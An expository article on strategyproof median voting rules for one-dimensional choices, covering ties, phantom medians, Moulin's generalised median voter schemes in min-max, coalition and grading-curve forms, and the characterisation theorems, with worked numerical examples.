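# Strategyproof median rules on a line, with ties and set-valued outcomes

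## Voting on a line, and where ties come from

A median voting rule is a way for a group to choose among answers that lie along a line, such as the size of a city budget or the temperature of a shared office. Each voter names a favourite answer, and the rule selects the middle one. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, value such rules because no voter can get a better outcome by naming a false favourite, as long as everyone likes outcomes less the further they are from their favourite. Duncan Black analysed the median in 1948. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of rules with the same property, the generalised median voter schemes. The schemes that treat all voters alike add fixed votes, called phantoms, to the real ones and take the median of them all.

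Ties complicate the median rule. With four voters, there are two middle favourites instead of one, and choosing the point halfway between them, the natural remedy, gives some voters a reason to lie about their favourites.

### Outcomes, preferences and rules

An ordered outcome set is a set of alternatives in one fixed linear order. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, give the examples of candidates on a left–right spectrum, grades from "Great" to "Terrible", and locations on a line. The set may be finite, like the grades, or an interval of the real line. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, allows any set of two or more real numbers, including sets with gaps. All voters share the order, so they agree on which points lie between which others even when they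 disagree about which point is best.

A voter's peak is his single most preferred alternative. His preference is single-peaked if alternatives get strictly worse for him as one moves away from the peak on either side. That is, if his peak is p, he strictly prefers x to y whenever y < x < p or p < x < y. On a scale from 0 to 10, a voter with peak 3 prefers 4 to 5, 5 to 9, and 2 to 1. The definition does not restrict how he compares alternatives on opposite sides of the peak. He may prefer 2 to 4, prefer 4 to 2, or like them equally, and he may even prefer 9 to 2, because the definition uses only the order of the alternatives on the line, not the distances between them.

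A profile is a list of preferences, one for each voter. A rule assigns an outcome to every reported profile, and its range is the set of outcomes it selects for at least one profile. Six properties of rules come up often.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | No voter can ever get an outcome he prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report | "The smallest reported peak wins": the lowest voter already has his favourite, and anyone else can only drag the outcome further below his own peak |
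| Tops-only | The outcome depends only on the voters' favourites | The smallest-peak rule qualifies; a majority vote between 4 and 6 does not, since two voters with peak 5 may vote differently |
| Anonymous | Exchanging ballots between voters leaves the outcome unchanged | The smallest-peak rule qualifies; "voter 1's peak wins" does not |
| Unanimous | If all voters have the same peak, that peak wins | The average of the peaks qualifies: if everyone reports 4, the average is 4 |
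| Onto | Every alternative wins at some profile | "Always choose 5" fails |
| Pareto efficient | No alternative is better than the outcome for every voter | With peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9, an outcome of 1 fails, because all four voters prefer 2 |

Strategyproofness is a demanding requirement because, as Jennings and colleagues stress, an honest report must be a voter's best choice even when his beliefs about the other voters are wrong. The benefit is that the rule's designer knows the outcome reflects the voters' true preferences.

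Of the last three properties in the table, Pareto efficiency implies unanimity, and a unanimous rule is onto. A strategyproof rule that is onto is also unanimous. Under an onto rule, every outcome x wins at some profile. Suppose we change the voters in that profile one at a time to preferences with peak x. The outcome stays at x at each step, because a voter whose switch moved it could recover x, now his favourite, by reporting his old preference. So x wins whenever all peaks are at x. If the rule is also tops-only, it is efficient. Jennings and colleagues show that under a strategyproof rule, raising one voter's reported peak never lowers the outcome. Together with unanimity, this means the outcome lies between the smallest and largest peaks, and on a line those are exactly the efficient outcomes.

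### Why restrict preferences

If voters may hold any preferences, strategyproofness is nearly impossible to achieve. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system free of chance can prevent strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, later stated the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem precisely: any rule that selects a single alternative from the voters' rankings without using chance is manipulable, is dictatorial, or has at most two possible outcomes. A rule is dictatorial if it guarantees one particular voter his first choice among the possible outcomes. The theorem holds whether or not ballots allow voters to express indifference.

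The theorem applies to rules that must accept every possible ranking, and single-peakedness excludes most rankings. Without this restriction, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting his favourite under the median rule. Take three voters with favourites 2, 3 and 7, so that the median is 3. Suppose the first voter likes 2 best, then 7, and ranks everything between them lower, so his preference is not single-peaked. If he reports 7, the ballots become 3, 7 and 7, and the median moves to 7, which he prefers to 3. A voter with a single-peaked preference and peak 2 would never want to do this, since he prefers 3 to 7.

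### Black's median

Black studied a committee that votes on motions in pairs. He looked for the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority, which theorists now call the Condorcet winner. When the number of voters n is odd and their peaks are ordered from lowest to highest, the median is the peak in position (n+1)/2. Voters with peaks at or above the median prefer it to any lower alternative, and there are at least (n+1)/2 of them, a majority. Voters with peaks at or below the median likewise form a majority against any higher alternative. With peaks 2, 3 and 7, the voters at 3 and 7 defeat any proposal below 3, and the voters at 2 and 3 defeat any proposal above it.

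*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with showing that the median is the Condorcet winner and that the rule is strategyproof, and Weymark does the same. But manipulation was not Black's main concern. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, points out that the 1948 paper assumes members vote according to their real valuations. Vlek still lists among the theorem's consequences that neither a single voter nor a group can get a motion they like better by changing their votes.

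If a group shifts the median by misreporting, at least one member of the group ends up worse off. Call the true median m. The outcome can fall below m only if more ballots lie below m than before, so at least one voter whose true peak is m or higher must report a number below m. That voter loses, because every outcome below m is worse for him than m. The same argument in reverse covers upward shifts. The result also applies to a voter acting alone, who is a group of one.

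Jennings and colleagues give a test for strategyproofness on a line that applies to rules using only voters' peaks. If a voter's peak lies below the outcome, no change in his ballot may lower the outcome, and if his peak lies above it, no change may raise it. This includes changes that would move the outcome past his peak. Suppose a voter with peak 3 could move the outcome from 5 to 1. Single-peakedness does not determine how he ranks points on opposite sides of his peak, so some voters with peak 3 would prefer 5 and others would prefer 1. A strategyproof rule must prevent all of them from gaining by misreporting their peaks.

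The average fails this test. With peaks 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4, but the voter at 3 can lower it to exactly 3, his peak, by reporting 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, worked out what happens when every voter behaves this way. A voter reports the bottom of the scale if the average would still be above his peak, and the top if it would still be below. Any other voter reports whatever number puts the average on his peak. In the example, the voters at 2 and 3 both report 0 and the voter at 7 reports 10, so the outcome is 3⅓, and no voter can gain by changing his ballot alone.

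The average has an advantage over the median in that it takes account of how far apart opinions are. If the voter at 7 moves to 10, the average rises from 4 to 5, while the median stays at 3. Renault and Trannoy argue that this can make averaging the better way to compromise in a polarised society, even with strategic voters. They also calculate that in a large electorate the strategic outcome lies at most about 0.21 of the scale's length from the average of the true peaks. But voters who exaggerate exploit this same sensitivity to distance. French firms can divide a training tax among several schools but typically give it all to one, which fits the prediction of extreme votes. In an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy cite, participants misreported less extremely, and outcomes fell between the honest average and the strategic one.

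### Four voters, two middle peaks

The running example from here on has four voters on the scale from 0 to 10, with peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9. The two middle peaks are 3, the lower median, and 7, the upper median. They tie against each other, two votes to two.

Statisticians usually take the midpoint, here 5. As a voting rule, the midpoint is tops-only, anonymous, unanimous, onto and Pareto efficient, but it is not strategyproof. If the voter at 3 reports 0, the ballots are 0, 2, 7 and 9, the middle two are 2 and 7, and the outcome is 4.5. Since 4.5 lies between 3 and 5, he prefers it to 5 whatever the rest of his preference looks like. Similarly, if the voter at 7 reports 10 while the others are honest, the middle two become 3 and 9, and the outcome moves up to 6, which he prefers to 5.

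The voters at 2 and 9 cannot gain by misreporting while the others are honest, but they can once the others exaggerate. If the voter at 3 reports 0 and the voter at 7 reports 10, the outcome is 5.5, and the voter at 2 can lower it to 4.5 by also reporting 0. The voter at 9 then has reason to report 10. The ballots end up as 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the outcome is 5 again, although no ballot shows a voter's true peak. The outcome matches the honest midpoint only by coincidence. If the third voter's peak had been 6, the honest midpoint would have been 4.5, and the same exaggeration would still have led to 5.

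The midpoint fails because it averages the two middle ballots, so either of those two voters can shift it by misreporting. Committing in advance to one of the two middle peaks removes the problem. Renault and Trannoy adopt the smaller one by convention, which gives 3 here. The lower median of four ballots is the second smallest, and the argument for the odd median applies unchanged. To push the second smallest ballot down, a voter at or above it must report something below it, which leaves him worse off. The rule does, however, slightly favour low outcomes over high ones whenever the two middle peaks differ.

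Black left the choice to a chair, and whether the rule is strategyproof depends on who the chair is and how he chooses. Suppose the chair is one of the four voters and his ballot also breaks the tie. This is the same as counting his peak twice and taking the median of five numbers. If the voter at 9 is the chair, the ballots are 2, 3, 7, 9 and 9, and 7 wins. The rule stays strategyproof, though it is no longer anonymous. Now suppose the chair is an outsider with peak 5.5 who picks whichever middle peak is nearer to his own. Between 3 and 7 he picks 7. If the voter at 3 reports 4.5, the middle peaks become 4.5 and 7, and the chair picks 4.5. The voter prefers 4.5 to 7, so he gains by misreporting his peak, and the rule is not strategyproof.

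### Where ties come from

The word "tie" covers five different situations on a line, and they do not all do harm.

There are two middle peaks whenever the number of voters is even and the middle ballots differ. The rule remains strategyproof if it always picks the lower median or always picks the upper one, but not if it picks their midpoint.

Several voters may share a peak, which causes no difficulty as long as the rule counts every ballot. With peaks 2, 2, 2, 7 and 9, the median is 2. If the rule counted repeated peaks only once, the median would be 7, even though three of the five voters have their peak at 2.

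A voter may be indifferent between outcomes on either side of his peak, as when someone with peak 5 likes 4 and 6 equally. Such ties affect whether the voters' peaks are enough to decide the outcome. For the median, they are enough as long as 5 is available. If the rule can select 4 and 6 but nothing between them, this voter has two best outcomes. Weymark notes that a single-peaked preference can have two best outcomes on a range with gaps, but never more. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) showed in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* that the class of strategyproof rules becomes strictly larger if every voter likes outcomes equally far from his peak equally well.

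A voter may have several favourites, such as a plateau of equally good outcomes from 3 to 6, and so no single peak to put on the ballot. A median rule then needs a way to choose which point of the plateau to count, and a poor choice can leave another voter worse off without benefiting anyone. Suppose two voters have every outcome from 0 to 10 as a favourite and a third has peak 9. Counting the first two at 5 makes 5 the median, although 9 would be better for the third voter and just as good for the others.

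Finally, the rule itself may return several outcomes, such as both 3 and 7, or the whole interval between them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to rules that allow tied outcomes, and Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether such a rule is manipulable until we specify how ties will be broken. In the running example, the voter at 3 can change the interval from [3, 7] to [2, 7] by reporting 0. He gains if the final outcome is the midpoint, which moves from 5 to 4.5, but loses if it is the lower end, which moves from his favourite outcome, 3, to 2.

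## How a generalised median voter scheme computes its outcome

An anonymous generalised median voter scheme, or phantom median rule, takes the median of the n voters' peaks and n+1 phantoms. This list has 2n+1 entries, which is always an odd number, so it has a single middle entry. Because that entry is itself a peak or a phantom, the rule needs only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. It therefore works for grades as well as budgets, even though there may be no grade halfway between "good" and "great".

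The lowest and highest phantoms are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. If four voters all have peak 9 and the phantoms are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, the median of the nine numbers is 6, although everyone would prefer 9. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, cite Moulin's result that a phantom median rule is efficient for single-peaked preferences exactly when it has a phantom at each end of the scale. Deleting the lowest and highest numbers from a list leaves its median unchanged, so an efficient rule for n voters needs only n−1 phantoms, which the designer may place anywhere on the scale.

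### Settling the four-voter tie

In the running example, with peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9, an efficient rule has three phantoms. The outcome is the fourth smallest of the seven peaks and phantoms.

| Phantoms | Peaks and phantoms in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 7, 9, 10 | 3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 5 |
| 0, 10, 10 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 9, 10, 10 | 7 |

The rule selects the lower median of any four peaks with the phantoms in the first row, and the upper median with those in the last row. In Weymark's general recipe, k of the n+1 phantoms are at the top of the scale and the rest are at the bottom, and the rule selects the kth smallest peak.

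The middle row gives 5, the same as the midpoint, but here the voter at 3 gains nothing by reporting 0. The phantoms, unlike the midpoint, don't depend on the voters' reports, so his false ballot changes the list to 0, 0, 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and the fourth number is still 5. He could change the outcome only by reporting a number above 5, which would raise it further from his peak.

The two rules agree in this example but not in general. With a phantom at 5, the outcome is 5 if the middle peaks lie on opposite sides of 5, and otherwise the middle peak nearer to 5. With peaks 2, 6, 8 and 9, the phantom rule selects 6, while the midpoint is 7.

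An outside chair also keeps the rule strategyproof if he adds his own peak to the list as a phantom instead of picking the nearer of the two middle peaks. If his peak is 5.5 and the middle peaks are 3 and 7, the outcome is 5.5, and it stays at 5.5 if the voter at 3 reports 4.5.

### A number for every group

Phantom median rules treat all voters alike, but some committees want to give their members unequal power. Moulin's general form allows this by replacing the n+1 phantoms with a number a_S, called the coalition parameter, for every group S of voters. The groups include the empty group ∅ and the group N of all voters, so there are 2^n parameters. Enlarging a group never raises its parameter, so a_T ≤ a_S whenever S is a subset of T.

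The rule selects

min over all groups S of max(a_S, the peaks of the voters in S).

For each group, the scheme finds the largest number among the group's parameter and its members' peaks. For the empty group, this is a_∅. The outcome is the smallest of the 2^n results.

If all members of a group S report peaks at or below the group's parameter a_S, the result for S is a_S, and the outcome cannot be higher than that whatever everyone else reports. Arribillaga and Massó also describe the calculation as a sweep up the line from the bottom. The sweep stops at the first point x where some group has its parameter and all its members' peaks at or below x, and x is the outcome.

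The rule is strategyproof because a voter cannot move the sweep's stopping point towards his peak by misreporting. If his peak lies above the outcome x, the group that stopped the sweep does not include him, so the sweep will stop at x or earlier whatever he reports. If his peak lies below x, he could stop the sweep sooner only through a group that includes him and whose parameter and other members' peaks are all below x. But his true peak is also below x, so such a group would have stopped the sweep before x when he was honest.

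The parameters also fix the range. The outcome never falls below a_N, because a_N is the lowest parameter, and never rises above a_∅, because of the empty group's result. Weymark shows that every available outcome between these two limits is selected when it is every voter's peak. On a line with no lowest or highest outcome, he allows parameters of minus or plus infinity, except that a_N cannot be plus infinity and a_∅ cannot be minus infinity, because the rule would then select no actual outcome.

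### Two voters with unequal power

Take two voters with peaks p₁ and p₂ on the scale from 0 to 10, and set a_∅ = 10, a_{1} = 4, a_{2} = 6 and a_N = 0. The formula becomes

min{10, max(p₁, 4), max(p₂, 6), max(p₁, p₂)}.

| p₁ | p₂ | The four results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10, 4, 9, 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 10, 9, 6, 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10, 5, 9, 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 10, 5, 6, 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 10, 9, 7, 9 | 7 |

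The first two rows show that the rule is not anonymous, since exchanging the ballots moves the outcome from 4 to 6. In the next two, the outcome is voter 1's peak, 5, whether voter 2's peak is lower or higher. Voter 1 is a dictator in this sense whenever his peak lies between 4 and 6. For such a peak, max(p₁, 4) equals p₁, while max(p₂, 6) is at least 6 and max(p₁, p₂) is at least p₁, so p₁ is the smallest of the four results.

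Voter 2 can affect the outcome when p₁ is below 4 or above 6. In the first case the outcome is the median of p₁, p₂ and 4, and in the second it is the median of p₁, p₂ and 6. By Arribillaga and Massó's test, a voter can affect an outcome x at some profile exactly when his joining some group lowers that group's parameter and x lies between the old and new values, inclusive. When voter 2 joins the empty group, the parameter falls from 10 to 6, and when he joins voter 1, it falls from 4 to 0. He can therefore affect outcomes from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, but none strictly between 4 and 6. For voter 1, the corresponding drops are from 10 to 4 and from 6 to 0, so he can affect every outcome on the scale.

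Jennings and colleagues use the mirror image of the min–max formula. For each group S, it takes the smallest number among a parameter and the members' peaks, and then it selects the largest of these results. The parameter for S in this version is the min–max parameter of everyone outside S. With peaks 2 and 9, the results for the empty group, voter 1, voter 2 and both voters are 0, 2, 4 and 2, so the outcome is 4, as before.

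### Reading the parameters off a rule

Anyone who can observe the outcomes of a min–max rule can recover its parameters. The parameter a_S is the outcome when everyone in S reports the bottom of the scale, 0, and everyone else reports the top, 10. Any group that includes someone outside S then has a result of 10, while any group T inside S has a result of a_T because all its ballots are 0. The smallest of these results is a_S, because S is the largest group inside S. In the two-voter example, the ballots (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10) give 0, 4, 6 and 10, which are a_N, a_{1}, a_{2} and a_∅. If the scale has no ends, Weymark takes the limit as the ballots in S move ever lower and the others ever higher.

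This method requires that parameters never rise as groups grow. Suppose the designer had set a_N to 7 instead of 0, above voter 1's parameter of 4. The result for both voters together would then be at least as large as the result for voter 1 alone, so the joint result would never decide the outcome, and the ballots (0, 0) would give 4. Lowering a_N from 7 to 4 would not change the rule. The requirement rules out such redundant values, so each rule has exactly one list of parameters.

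Jennings and colleagues start from these extreme profiles. Their phantom function assigns an outcome to every profile in which each voter reports one end of the scale, and moving a voter from the bottom to the top never lowers that outcome. Its 2^n values are the same numbers as the coalition parameters. They recover the outcome at an ordinary profile by moving voters below the outcome to the bottom and voters above it to the top, which leaves the outcome unchanged. If no ballot equals the outcome, these moves produce an extreme profile with the same outcome. For example, peaks 2 and 9 move to (0, 10), where the phantom function gives 4, so the outcome is 4. If some ballot equals the outcome, the outcome lies between two values of the phantom function, one with the voters at that point moved to the bottom and one with them moved to the top. With peaks 5 and 9, these values are 4 and 10, and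 the outcome is 5.

The outcomes at extreme profiles identify a rule only if it is a generalised median voter scheme. With four voters, the midpoint rule gives 10 when at most one voter reports 0, 5 when two do, and 0 when three or four do. The rule with phantoms 0, 5 and 10 gives the same outcomes at all 16 extreme profiles, but the two rules give different outcomes when the voters report 2, 6, 8 and 9.

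Exaggeration can eliminate even that gap. Under the midpoint rule, voters with those four peaks could report 0, 2, 10 and 10, which gives a midpoint of 6, and no voter could gain by changing only their own ballot. The phantom rule also gives 6, but from honest ballots.

### From groups back to phantoms

A phantom median rule is a min–max rule whose parameters depend only on the size of the group. Moulin proved his results on the two forms separately, and Weymark later derived the phantom form from the min–max form. His derivation starts from the fact that the median of 2n+1 numbers is the smallest value you can get by choosing n+1 of them and taking their maximum. If you choose the n+1 smallest numbers, the maximum is the median, and any other choice gives a maximum at least as large.

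Now let the 2n+1 numbers be n peaks and n+1 phantoms, with the phantoms labelled from highest to lowest as b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ … ≥ bₙ. With two voters there are five numbers and ten ways to choose three of them:

- The three phantoms have maximum b₀.
- Voter 1's peak can go with any two phantoms. The smallest maximum comes from the two lowest phantoms and is max(p₁, b₁).
- In the same way, voter 2's peak with two phantoms gives at best max(p₂, b₁).
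- Both peaks can go with any one phantom, and the lowest phantom gives max(p₁, p₂, b₂).

The median is therefore

min{b₀, max(p₁, b₁), max(p₂, b₁), max(p₁, p₂, b₂)}.

This is the min–max formula with a_∅ = b₀, a_{1} = a_{2} = b₁ and a_N = b₂. The same reasoning works for any number n of voters. A group S of k voters needs n+1−k phantoms to make up n+1 numbers. The lowest ones available are bₖ to bₙ, and the largest of these is bₖ, so a_S = bₖ.

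Conversely, every anonymous min–max rule has this form. If two groups have the same size, the extreme profiles that reveal their parameters contain the same ballots in a different order. An anonymous rule gives both profiles the same outcome, so the two parameters are equal. For the four-voter rule with phantoms 0, 5 and 10, the parameters for groups of zero to four voters are 10, 10, 5, 0 and 0. The two-voter rule with parameters 4 and 6 does not have this form, because its two one-member groups have different parameters.

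### A yes-or-no vote at every point

In *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (1993), Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti studied generalised median voter schemes on a line and in several dimensions. Their version of the rule replaces the parameters with a list of winning coalitions for each point y. The rule works as if there were a vote at each y on whether the outcome should be at most y. Voters with peaks at or below y vote yes, and the proposal passes if they form a winning coalition at y. The outcome is the lowest y at which the proposal passes.

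In terms of the min–max form, a coalition S is winning at y if a_S ≤ y. The min–max outcome is at most y exactly when some coalition is winning at y and all its members' peaks are at or below y. If any coalition meets both conditions, so does the full set of voters with peaks at or below y, because enlarging a coalition never raises its parameter, so it is enough to check that set. The winning coalitions in the two-voter example are as follows.

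| Point y | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| From 0 up to but not including 4 | {1, 2} |
| From 4 up to but not including 6 | {1} and {1, 2} |
| From 6 up to but not including 10 | {1}, {2} and {1, 2} |
| 10 | Every group, including the empty one |

A winning coalition stays winning if it gains members or if y rises. This keeps the votes consistent, since a proposal that passes at 5 also passes at 6. The table also shows voter 1's dictatorship, since from 4 up to 6 his vote passes the proposal and voter 2's vote alone does not.

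For the four-voter tie, this form shows where the three phantom rules require different numbers of yes votes. The lower median needs two yes votes at every point below 10, and the upper median needs three. The rule with a phantom at 5 needs three yes votes below 5 and two from 5 upwards. All three rules agree unless the vote is split two against two, so the middle phantom breaks ties according to the location of the proposal, not the ballots.

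Jennings and colleagues find this form less practical than the others on a line but value it because it extends to several dimensions. They say the original theorem covered only finite outcome sets and rules under which every alternative can win. They remove both limits by defining the winning coalitions directly from the phantom function.

### Phantoms that depend on the order of the voters

A rule that treats voters differently can still be a median if its phantoms can vary. In the augmented median from Ching's *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"* (1998), the designer specifies 2^n parameters, and the order of the peaks determines which n+1 of them serve as phantoms. When the voters are ordered from lowest peak to highest, the phantoms are the coalition parameters of the empty group, the lowest voter, the two lowest voters, and so on up to the group of all voters.

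These n+1 groups are enough. Take any group S and add everyone whose peak is no higher than the highest peak in S. The highest peak stays the same and the parameter does not rise, so the enlarged group's result is no higher than that of S. S can therefore be left out of the min–max formula unless it consists of the lowest voters in the line. The remaining parameters never rise from one group to the next, and by Weymark's argument they serve as the phantoms of an ordinary median.

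In the two-voter example, the phantoms at 0 and 10 cancel, leaving one phantom that is at 4 when voter 1 has the lower peak and at 6 when voter 2 does. With voter 1's peak at 2 and voter 2's at 9, the outcome is the median of 2, 9 and 4, which is 4. If the voters swap peaks, it is the median of 9, 2 and 6, which is 6. If voter 1's peak is 5, the outcome is always 5, because the phantom is at 4 when voter 2's peak is higher and at 6 when it is lower, so 5 is the median either way.

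A moving phantom does not allow the manipulation that the midpoint does. A voter can move the phantom only by changing places with another voter, and the false report this requires harms him more than the phantom's move could help. For example, if voter 1's peak is 9, voter 2's is 2 and the phantom is at 6, the outcome is 6. Voter 2 would prefer the phantom to be at 4, but to move it there he must report a peak above 9. The outcome is then the median of 9, his false peak and 4, which is 9, farther from his true peak than 6.

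#### Voters who share a peak

When voters share a peak, their order in the line is arbitrary, and different orders can bring in different phantoms, but the outcome is the same. Suppose voters i and j share the peak p, and let L be the group of voters ahead of them. If i goes first, the formula compares max(p, a_{L+i}) with max(p, a_{L+i+j}), where L+i means L together with voter i. The second is never larger, since its group contains the other, so the first can be ignored. The same is true of max(p, a_{L+j}) if j goes first. Only the term for the group that includes both voters matters, and it is the same in either order. With three or more voters at the same peak, any two neighbours in the line can swap places without changing the outcome, and repeated swaps produce every possible order.

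Suppose three voters have peaks 3, 3 and 8, and let a_∅ = 10, a_{1} = 6, a_{2} = 9, a_{1,2} = 5 and a_N = 0. Voters 1 and 2 are tied, so either can be placed first. If voter 1 is first, the phantoms are 10, 6, 5 and 0, and the peaks and phantoms in order are 0, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, with median 5. If voter 2 is first, 9 replaces 6 and the order is 0, 3, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10, so the median is still 5.

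### Grading curves

Jennings and colleagues also give a form in which the outcome is the point where two lines on a graph cross. One line is y itself, and the other is the parameter of the group of voters with peaks strictly below y. As y rises, this group can only grow, so its parameter falls or stays level. The outcome is the largest y that does not exceed the parameter. In the two-voter example with peaks 9 and 2, only voter 2 is below 6, and the parameter for voter 2 alone is 6, so y = 6 qualifies. For any larger y the parameter is at most 6, so the outcome is 6.

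For anonymous rules, the parameters reduce to a single increasing function g, the grading curve, which gives the share of voters that must support each level. The outcome is the largest y for which the share of ballots at or above y is at least g(y). With g(y) = y/10, at least half the ballots must be at 5 or higher for the outcome to be at least 5, and at least 80 percent must be at 8 or higher for it to be at least 8. In the running example, the outcome is 5 because two of the four ballots are at or above 5, which is just enough. Levels above 5 and up to 7 have the same two supporters but need more than half the ballots, and levels above 7 have even less support.

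This curve corresponds to evenly spaced phantoms. For four voters they are 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, and the median of these and the four peaks is again 5. If a fifth voter with peak 8 joins, the phantoms become 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but the curve stays the same. Three of the five ballots are at or above 6, which is exactly the 60 percent that the curve requires, so the outcome is 6. The median of the five peaks and six phantoms is also 6. A grading curve can therefore define a rule before the number of voters is known, whereas a list of phantoms works for only one number of voters.

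### Parameters and computing time

All these forms describe the same rules, but they differ in how much the designer must specify and how long the outcome takes to compute. Jennings and colleagues compare the computing times. The expressions below show how these times grow with the number of voters, ignoring constant factors. In them, f(n) is the time needed to look up one value of the phantom function. The first row follows from sorting the list.

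| Form | What the designer specifies | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom median (anonymous rules only) | n+1 numbers, or n−1 for an efficient rule | n log n |
| Min–max | 2^n numbers | 2^n (n + f(n)) |
| Winning coalitions | A list of groups for every point | 2^n (n + f(n)) |
| Augmented median | 2^n numbers, of which each profile uses n+1 | n (log n + f(n)) |
| Curve, general case | 2^n numbers | log n (n + f(n)) |
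| Grading curve (anonymous rules only) | One function | As above, with a quick lookup |

With 20 voters, the min–max formula runs through 1,048,576 groups, while the augmented median looks up 21 parameters. The curve form needs about five or six lookups because it can use binary search, which tests a ballot in the middle of the line, discards the half that cannot contain the crossing point, and repeats.

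The rules are quick to compute in either the min–max or the winning-coalition form, and take exponential time only if a computer follows the formulas literally and works through every group of voters. Jennings and colleagues assume that it does when they compare these forms with the curve form and conclude that the curve form is computationally superior. The min–max formula can skip all but the n+1 groups made up of the lowest voters, which reduces its running time to that of the augmented median. With winning coalitions, a computer can check just the set of yes voters at each point, and can use binary search too.

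Specifying the parameters is harder to avoid. If 20 voters all have different powers, the designer may have to choose more than a million numbers, whichever general form he uses. In practice, a simple principle can generate them. Jennings and colleagues consider voters with weights, where a group's parameter depends only on its share of the total weight. An example is Black's committee of four, in which the chair's ballot counts twice, so the total weight is 5. A group's parameter is 0 if its weight is at least 3, and 10 otherwise, so four weights and one threshold determine all 16 parameters. If the chair is the voter at 9, then counting up from the lowest position, the voters at 2, 3 and 7 are the first to reach a weight of 3, so 7 wins, as before.

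## Why no other rules are strategyproof

Moulin proved in 1980 that every strategyproof rule that uses only the voters' peaks is a min–max rule, even if its designer described it in different terms. A designer who does not want to choose 2^n parameters therefore cannot find another kind of strategyproof rule among those that use only peaks.

One example is the rule an oil consortium adopted in 1954 to set Iran's total annual output, which Border and Jordan (1981) describe in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*. Each member company voted for a level, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share of the output. The consortium chose the highest level that companies with at least 70 percent of the weight had voted to meet or exceed. In min–max form, a group of companies has its parameter at the bottom of the scale if it holds more than 30 percent of the weight, and at the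 top otherwise.

### The theorems

Moulin took the outcomes to be all real numbers and allowed voters any single-peaked preferences. The first three rows below are his results, and the last is Weymark's. In each row, the rules with the listed properties are exactly those of the form shown, where p₁, …, pₙ are the voters' peaks.

| Properties | Form of the rule | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof, tops-only | min over all groups S of max(a_S, the peaks in S), where a_T ≤ a_S whenever S is a subset of T | 2^n |
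| Strategyproof, tops-only, anonymous | med{p₁, …, pₙ, b₀, …, bₙ} | n+1 |
| Strategyproof, anonymous, efficient | med{p₁, …, pₙ, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁} | n−1 |
| Strategyproof, efficient | The first form, with a_∅ at the top of the scale and a_N at the bottom | 2^n − 2 |

Moulin assumed tops-only in the third row as well, but Weymark showed that it follows from the other properties. Moulin also noted that his results hold for finite sets of outcomes. Weymark proved them for any set of at least two real numbers, including sets with gaps.

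Some papers define the class more narrowly. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) places a_N at the bottom and a_∅ at the top by definition, so its generalised median voter schemes are only the onto ones.

### Min–max rules are uncompromising

Each theorem claims that the listed rules are strategyproof, which is easy to prove, and that no others are, which is hard. The proof of the first claim uses two properties of min–max rules. They are monotone, meaning that raising a reported peak never lowers the outcome, because raising a number in the formula cannot lower any of the maxima or the smallest of them. They are also uncompromising (a property that Border and Jordan studied), meaning that a voter whose peak lies on one side of the outcome cannot move it by reporting a different peak on the same side.

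To prove the second property, suppose the outcome is x and a voter whose peak is above x reports a different number that is at least x. Some group has x as its result, and the voter is not in it, because his peak would have pushed its result above x. That group's result is therefore still x, so the outcome cannot rise. The outcome could fall only if some group's result were now below x. Any group that includes him has a result of at least x, because his report is at least x, and the results of groups without him have not changed. So the outcome stays at x.

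A voter whose peak is below x cannot change the outcome by reporting another number that is x or lower. When he reports honestly, every group's result is at least x. In each group that includes him, his peak is below x, so the parameter or another member's peak must be at least x. Every result therefore stays at least x when he changes his report. The group whose result was exactly x keeps that result, because his new report does not exceed x.

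The sweep already proves that min–max rules are strategyproof, and these two properties give a second proof. If a voter's peak is above the outcome, reporting a different peak above the outcome doesn't change it, and by monotonicity, reporting one below can only lower it. The reverse holds for a voter whose peak is below the outcome.

Conversely, every strategyproof tops-only rule is uncompromising. Suppose a voter's peak is 3 and the outcome is 5, and let y be the outcome if he reports 1 instead.

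- If y is at least 3 but below 5, he prefers it to 5 and gains by reporting 1.
- If y is below 3, a voter with peak 3 who prefers y to 5 gains by reporting 1. His honest ballot also leads to 5, because the rule is tops-only.
- If y is above 5, a voter whose true peak is 1 gains by reporting 3, which brings the outcome down from y to 5.

This leaves only y = 5. Protopapas (2018), in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, proves that a rule is strategyproof and tops-only exactly when it is uncompromising.

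### What one voter can reach

The proof of the hard half of the theorem starts with a single voter's option set, which is the set of outcomes he can bring about by changing his ballot while everyone else's stays fixed. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, traces the idea to work by several economists in the early 1980s. Interest in strategyproof rules revived after 1990, which Weymark attributes largely to Barberà and Peleg's use of option sets to prove a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

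Under a strategyproof rule, a voter who votes honestly always gets his best outcome in the option set. If he got anything worse, he could instead submit a ballot that leads to the better outcome.

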